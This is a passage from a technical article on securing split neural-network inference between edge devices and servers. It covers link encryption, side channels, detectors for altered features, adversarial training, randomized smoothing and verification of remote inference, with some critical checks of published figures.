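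llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, is a more direct example. One of its tools can spread a model's computation over several machines on a network. The tool's documentation calls it "fragile and insecure" and tells users never to run it on an open network. According to a code review on Root Cause, a security blog, the server has no authentication. Its replies consist of a length followed by the data, so nothing in them would reveal a change.

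An attacker may be able to take over such a server as well as alter the features. Red Hat (2026) recorded a flaw in the tool that let anyone who could reach the server over the network take control of it without a password. The developers have since fixed it, but the warning against open networks applies more generally. Users can reduce the risk by sending the traffic through an encrypted tunnel that accepts connections only from their own machines.

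These examples show that a split system can easily end up unprotected, but they don't show how often this happens. A commercial camera maker may well use TLS by default, while an experimenter connecting two computers at home may not.

### Where a tag cannot be used

An authentication tag works only if every bit arrives exactly as the device sent it. In systems that send the feature values directly as a radio signal, noise changes every value slightly, so a tag would fail even without an attacker. Designers of these systems have to limit the effect of interference in other ways or send bits instead.

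### Sizes, timing and lost messages

Encryption doesn't hide the length of a message, so an eavesdropper can still use the length to narrow down which network is running and where it is split. If the device compresses its features, their size may also reveal how much is happening in the picture. Timing can reveal even more. If a camera transmits only when something moves, an eavesdropper learns when people come and go without decrypting anything.

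A device can hide these patterns by padding messages to a fixed length and sending them at fixed intervals, but this can use much more bandwidth. If a system switches between layers 12 and 20 of VGG19, padding every message to the larger size would increase layer 20's messages from 401 kB to 1.6 MB. For many cameras, saving bandwidth probably matters more than hiding the cut point.

Even with TLS, an attacker on the path can drop or delay messages. Altering them has much the same effect, because TLS closes the connection when a tag is wrong. The system then gets no answer instead of a false one, and it can at least detect that. Its designer has to decide how it responds. A gate could stay closed and a vehicle could slow down, but a security system that does nothing when its features stop arriving lets a burglar disable it by blocking the link.

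### Certificates and stolen keys

Tags don't help if the camera has set up its keys with the attacker. The camera must therefore check that the server's certificate comes from an authority it trusts. Gillot and colleagues turned this check off in their benchmark to avoid setting up trusted authorities for every combination. That was reasonable for measuring speed, since the devices still verified the server's signature. In a real camera, the same setting would let attackers present a certificate they made themselves, sign the exchange with the matching key and read or change everything that follows.

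The server must identify the camera too, or anyone could connect and send invented features. It can require a certificate from each camera or give each one a secret key in advance. ESPHome's encrypted mode uses a secret key shared between the device and the home server. Each camera should have its own key, because a thief who extracts a shared key from one camera can impersonate all the others.

Even a key that never leaves the device can leak through a side channel, such as the chip's power use. Gillot and colleagues cite a 2018 attack that broke one of wolfSSL's signature methods using 4,000 recordings of power use. An attacker needs physical access to make such recordings, and a camera on a lamp post is easier to reach than a server in a locked room.

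*Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* describes a slow side channel that leaks either the features or the encryption key, even though the link is encrypted. The key is a much more practical target because it is much smaller. At one byte per second, an attacker would need 16 seconds to extract a 16-byte key, more than four and a half days for one set of VGG19's features, and about 18 years for the weights of the whole network.

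If only the features leak, the attacker could train a surrogate model but couldn't produce valid tags. If an AES-GCM session key leaks, the attacker could decrypt that session's messages and, if also on the path, forge new ones. Frequent key changes limit how long a stolen key remains useful, unless the side channel keeps leaking the new ones.

Some attackers record encrypted traffic and wait for a quantum computer that can break the key exchange. Gillot and colleagues tested a key exchange and a signature designed to resist quantum computers, and together they took 115 ms on the ESP32 and 197 ms on the Pico W. The new key exchange is more urgent because it keeps traffic recorded today from being decrypted later. The signature is less urgent because an attacker can't use a future computer to change an answer the server has already given.

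### When one of the machines is dishonest

An authentication tag proves that a message came from someone with the key and that nobody changed it on the way. But if an attacker takes over the camera, its software will compute a valid tag for any features the attacker chooses, and features computed from a misleading picture also get a valid tag. Encrypting the link doesn't hide the features from a malicious server.

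## Detecting altered features at the receiving device

A server that can't rely on authentication tags can still inspect the features before using them. Yousefi and Debroy built a detector that does this and tested it against AdVAR-DNN, an attack in which a VAE generates the replacement features. The detector runs on the server before the local part of the network and blocks the messages it flags. It doesn't use the network's weights, the original picture or examples of attacks.

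### What the detector measures

The detector has its own VAE, which compresses each message h into a code of 128 numbers and then rebuilds the features from that code as h_r. Yousefi and Debroy trained it only on normal features, so it should rebuild those well and unusual ones badly. During training, an extra component shifts the codes to imitate abnormal messages, so that the VAE learns to treat normal and abnormal messages differently. Each network and cut point needs a separate VAE.

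The detector computes four numbers for every message:

- the reconstruction error, ‖h − h_r‖²
- the latent shift, which measures how far the message's code lies from where the code of a normal message should be
- the median of the residuals |h − h_r|, of which there is one per feature
- the median absolute deviation (MAD) of the residuals, which is the median distance between the residuals and their own median.

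A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the usual values of these four numbers, using only normal messages, and then flags any message that falls outside it.

### Why noise looks like an attack

Radio interference often comes in bursts that change a few features greatly and barely affect the rest. Yousefi and Debroy simulated these bursts at several levels. Moderate noise corrupted 1% of the features in 30% of the messages, and severe noise corrupted 10% of the features in the same share of messages.

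The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared residuals, so one very large residual can dominate it. An invented example with five features shows the problem.

| Message | Residuals | Reconstruction error | Median | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Normal, with a noise burst | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 5.0 | 25.18 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Generated by an attacker | 1.5, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.9 | 25.75 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

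The burst and the attack have almost the same reconstruction error, but the attack's median is eleven times the burst's. Noise can't move the median far unless it corrupts about half the values, and even the extreme noise in the experiments corrupted only 15%.

The example overstates how well the median works, because the VAE computes its code from all the features together. A single corrupted value shifts the code and changes how the VAE rebuilds every other feature, so the residuals of untouched features grow too. This may be why heavy noise still defeated the detector.

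### Results at different noise levels and cut points

The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the detector rates a random altered message as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for VGG19 split at layer 20, with and without the two noise features (the median and the MAD).

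| Noise | Strength 0.8, with | Strength 0.8, without | Strength 1, with | Strength 1, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.815 | 0.443 | 0.857 | 0.730 |
| Severe | 0.555 | 0.314 | 0.657 | 0.647 |
| Extreme | 0.465 | 0.434 | 0.594 | 0.510 |

Under moderate noise, the noise features turned a useless detector into a fairly good one. They helped much less under severe noise, and at full attack strength they made almost no difference. Severe noise had barely affected VGG19's accuracy, so as noise increases, the detector fails well before the network does.

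Detection worked far better at earlier cuts. Under severe noise at strength 0.8, the AUROC was 1.000 at layers 12 and 16 and 0.994 at layer 18. Yousefi and Debroy say detection drops at layer 20 because features generated for deeper layers look more like real ones. This fits the attack results, in which the attacker's VAE made the fewest reconstruction errors at layer 20. The detector therefore seems to catch poorly forged features, and an attacker with a better generator might evade it at the earlier cuts too.

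The results for the other networks are less consistent. For AlexNet, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.92 under moderate noise and between 0.53 and 0.71 under extreme noise. For MobileNet cut at layer 40, it rose from 0.830 under moderate noise to 0.981 under severe noise, although more noise should make an attack harder to detect. Variation between runs may explain some of this. The noise features also didn't always help. For MobileNet cut at layer 50 under severe noise, the AUROC was 0.926 with them and 0.928 without.

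The stated make-up of the test doesn't match the reported scores. Yousefi and Debroy describe a set of 4,000 messages, of which 1,200 (30%) were altered. For moderate noise at strength 0.8, they report an accuracy of 0.852, which means 592 mistakes, and an F1 score of 0.877. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + mistakes)

With 592 mistakes, a score of 0.877 requires about 2,110 caught attacks, but the set contains only 1,200. At least half of the messages used to compute these scores must have been altered. The AUROC is the safer figure to use because it doesn't depend on the proportion of altered messages.

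Checking one message took between 6.5 and 47 milliseconds on a server with a graphics card, depending on the number of features. Yousefi and Debroy call this minimal, but Kang and colleagues timed a server that ran all of AlexNet in 6 milliseconds, so the check may take longer than the calculation it protects.

On an ordinary digital link, which resends damaged packets, the detector should perform almost as well as it does without noise, but an authentication tag would detect altered features better. A detector is more useful when the device sends feature values directly as a radio signal, but noise then distorts the features and makes the detector less effective.

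### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Yousefi and Debroy also tested a simpler version that uses only the reconstruction error and the latent shift, and flags a message if this pair of values is too far from the normal pairs. The table shows the results expected from this version's error rates for a million messages, 1,000 of which an attacker has altered.

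| | Clean link | Noisy link |
|---|---|---|
| Share of altered messages flagged | 94.5% | 95.8% |
| Share of genuine messages flagged | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| Correct alarms | 945 | 958 |
| False alarms | 3,996 | 300,699 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 19% | 0.3% |

In the experiment itself, 99.6% of alarms were correct on the clean link and 77.8% on the noisy one. Those figures are much higher because about half of the test messages were altered, judging by the error rates.

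A camera that sends one picture per second would cause about 345 false alarms a day on the clean link and 26,000 on the noisy one. If the server blocks every flagged message, it loses almost a third of the genuine pictures on the noisy link.

The noise features improve these numbers, but not enough. With them, the average of the two success rates (attacks caught and genuine messages passed) was 84.5% for VGG19 cut at layer 20 under moderate noise at strength 0.8. If both rates were equal, the detector would flag 15.5% of genuine messages, and only about one alarm in 200 would be for a real attack.

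A server could wait for several alarms in a row before reporting an attack, since an attacker who wants to hide a person walking past has to alter many frames. Three consecutive false alarms would be extremely rare on the clean link if the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a fixed camera sends nearly identical frames, so one odd but genuine scene could keep setting off the alarm for minutes.

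### A clean start and an ignorant attacker

Yousefi and Debroy assume that nobody attacks the system while the detector collects its normal messages. An attacker already on the link could insert generated features during this period, and the detector would learn to accept them. The operator can avoid this by running the mobile part of the network on the server with known pictures, which produces normal features without using the link. The training data would then lack the link's noise, so the operator would have to simulate it. The pictures must also cover the conditions the camera will see later, or the detector may mistake a change such as the first snowfall for an attack.

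Yousefi and Debroy also assume that the attacker has no access to the detector and can't find out which messages it flags. But an eavesdropper collects the same kind of features that the detector learns from, and could use them to train a similar detector. The attacker could then generate many candidate messages and send only those that their own detector doesn't flag. Yousefi and Debroy did not test such an attacker. Some other defences have fared poorly against attacks tailored to them. *Where to Defend?* (Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which many defences that add mechanisms to adversarial training were less robust to such attacks than adversarial training alone.

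An attacker needs no knowledge of the detector to replay a recorded message, because the message is genuine. A small gradient-based perturbation could also evade the detector. If it changes no feature by more than 0.01, it adds little to any residual directly and may barely change the median.

### Training the local part on altered features

Instead of looking for altered features, an engineer can use adversarial training to make the local part less sensitive to them. Applied to the transmitted features instead of pictures, the goal is to minimise the average of

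½ L(h) + ½ max L(h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss and the maximum is over all permitted perturbations. In practice, PGD finds an approximate maximum. Only the server's half of the network has to change, so the engineer doesn't need to update any cameras.

Slim and colleagues studied where in the network to apply this training. Their system sends sentences by radio. It turns each word into 128 numbers (the embedding), processes these in an encoder and compresses the result to 16 numbers for transmission. They scored the reconstructed sentences with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the words match the original.

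An attack on the encoder's output reduced the score to about 0.10. Training at that point raised it to 0.64, but lowered the score for unaltered sentences by 0.26. Under an attack on the embedding, the retrained network also scored 0.444 lower than one without this training. Training at the embedding worked better overall and helped against attacks at both points. Perturbing the 16 transmitted numbers lowered the score by only about 0.04 even without training, so training there could add little.

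Two-class sentiment classifiers fared worse. Three of the four trained versions gave almost every sentence the same answer, even without an attack. The fourth, trained on the 16 transmitted numbers, still worked but was more vulnerable than the untrained classifier to attacks on the embedding. Slim and colleagues suspect that a smaller ε or more classes would keep trained classifiers from giving the same answer to almost everything. For a split network, the lesson is to train at the cut point the system will use, and to repeat the training for every cut point if the cut can move.

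Training on perturbed images is a poor substitute for detecting altered features. In simulations of wireless image transmission, *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* found that such training gave only limited protection when the attacker altered the transmitted features.

The receiving device can also clean the signal with a diffusion model before using it. Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on CIFAR-100 in *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats*. Their simulated attacker transmitted at about a third of the sender's reference power and accounted for the defence when computing the perturbation.

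| Defence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Adversarial training | 33% |
| Diffusion clean-up | 40% |
| Clean-up with a controller | 52% |

The controller adjusts the transmitting power, the bandwidth and the number of clean-up steps as conditions change. The attacker knew the controller's current settings but not its internal state. Even this defence left almost half of the answers wrong. It also adds a delay, as 15 clean-up steps took about 19 milliseconds in the model that Fallahreyhani and colleagues used.

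Ordinary channel noise during training can also help. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, argue that it makes the receiver's network smoother, so that a small change in the signal causes only a small change in the output. If the output never changes by more than G times the change in the signal, the attacker's power must be at least

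(√D₁ − √D₀)² / G²

where D₀ is the error in the reconstructed picture without an attack and D₁ is the error the attacker wants. Halving G therefore quadruples the minimum power. In their experiments, an attacker needed up to 14 to 16 times as much power against such a system as against conventional radio coding to cause the same distortion. This result concerns the quality of reconstructed pictures. A classifier can change its answer after a much smaller distortion.

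All these methods target small perturbations. They cannot help against replay, because a robust network produces the same output for a replayed message as it did for the original, and a clean-up step has no perturbation to remove.

### Smoothing the answer

Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The server makes many copies of h, adds different random noise to each, runs the local part on all of them and takes a majority vote. A small δ can't change the outcome if the winning class has a clear enough lead. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such guarantees, gives the safe distance as

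r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the two leading classes. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, for example 0.9 into 1.28. No perturbation with an l2 norm below r can change the vote.

The guarantee does not require a special kind of network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that it depends only on the vote share, the noise level and the size of the perturbation, so a server can apply it to the local part alone. The guarantee covers only changes made where the server adds the noise, and *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) makes the same point about sound recordings. Adding noise to h therefore protects against changes to h but guarantees nothing about changes to the picture.

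The safe distance r is short for large sets of features. With σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, r is 0.32. Changing each of VGG19's 100,352 features by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 3.2, ten times as large. Covering it would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5, but a standard deviation of 1 reduced ResNet152's accuracy to 21% in the outlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues. With a 12-channel bottleneck that sends 2,352 numbers, the same change per feature has a norm of 0.49, and a standard deviation of 0.38 would be enough. Smoothing therefore suits narrow bottlenecks much better, provided the network stays accurate under that noise.

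Smoothing is also slow. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that the guarantee typically takes tens of thousands of passes per input. They replaced most of the sampling with a direct calculation, which made computing the guarantee up to 494 times as fast on small devices. A split network needs less computation because the server repeats only the local part. For VGG19 cut at layer 20, 10,000 passes through the remaining layers would need about as many multiplications as 62 runs of the whole network.

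An attacker who can rewrite messages can change them by more than the distance the guarantee covers. If the attacker replays an earlier message, the vote on it may be almost unanimous, and the server will then obtain a valid guarantee for the wrong answer.

### Checking the computation itself

Other research has developed methods to check whether a remote machine ran the network correctly. These methods are usually meant to detect a compromised machine rather than a compromised link, but some would also detect altered features because they compare the result with the original input.

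*CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) describes an early form of this detection for devices that hand over a whole inference to an untrusted helper. In one part, a small network computes a short string of bits from the picture, a second function computes another from the helper's output, and the two strings should nearly match. For AlexNet, this check took about 1% as many multiplications as the inference. In the other part, the owner retrains the last layer to give many redundant outputs, such as 100 for ten classes. Secret groups of outputs each encode the full answer, so altering a few outputs makes the groups disagree.

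CheckNet detected random outputs with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 and targeted changes with 0.95 to 0.97. It did worst on replayed results, with 0.87 to 0.88, because these are valid outputs for another picture and only the first check can catch them. Replacing features on the link would have much the same effect as replaying results. The camera still has the picture, so it could detect the mismatch, but only if the server sends its outputs back. If the server acts on the outputs itself, the camera would have to send the bit string along with the features, and an attacker on an unprotected link could replace both.

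More recent methods deal with language models. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lets customers check that a provider ran the promised model. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer's features, which are the least sensitive to rounding, and encodes them in 258 bytes. The checker reruns the model and compares the values, allowing for small differences because graphics chips round differently. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, though Ong and colleagues expect subtle changes to be harder to detect.

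A checker with the original picture and the whole network would almost certainly notice features that an attacker had replayed or generated. But rerunning the whole network for every picture would remove the benefit of splitting it, so a phone could only make spot checks, comparing its own answer with the server's. If it checked one picture in 100 at random, it would have a 95% chance of checking at least one of 300 altered messages, but only a 1% chance of catching the altered message if there were just one.

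*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets a checker verify a server's inference without rerunning the whole model. The server first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to all its intermediate results. The checker then picks some of those results, and the server must reveal them with proofs that they match the commitment. The checker recomputes only the sampled steps. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, this added 0.97% to the inference time for the server and 0.12% for the checker. The method detected 96% of the attacks in the paper's tests, compared with 83% for TOPLOC.

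Checking sampled steps of the server's computation would not by itself detect a man in the middle, because an honest server that receives altered features still computes f correctly from them. The device would also have to compare some of the features it sent with those the server committed to. A few comparisons would reveal a replacement, because nearly all the numbers differ. The server must also sign the commitment, or the attacker could forge one containing the original features. But if the server has a signing key, it could use the key to authenticate the link in the first place.

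A fingerprint like TOPLOC's might be more useful on a radio link that sends feature values directly. The device could compute a fingerprint of h, a few hundred bytes long, and send it separately as authenticated bits. The server could then compare it with the noisy features it receives. The comparison would tolerate slight noise, which an ordinary tag can't, and it should expose a replayed message. However, it would also let through perturbations no larger than the noise it tolerates. Bursts of interference would also cause problems, because they create large false values and the fingerprint relies on the largest values.
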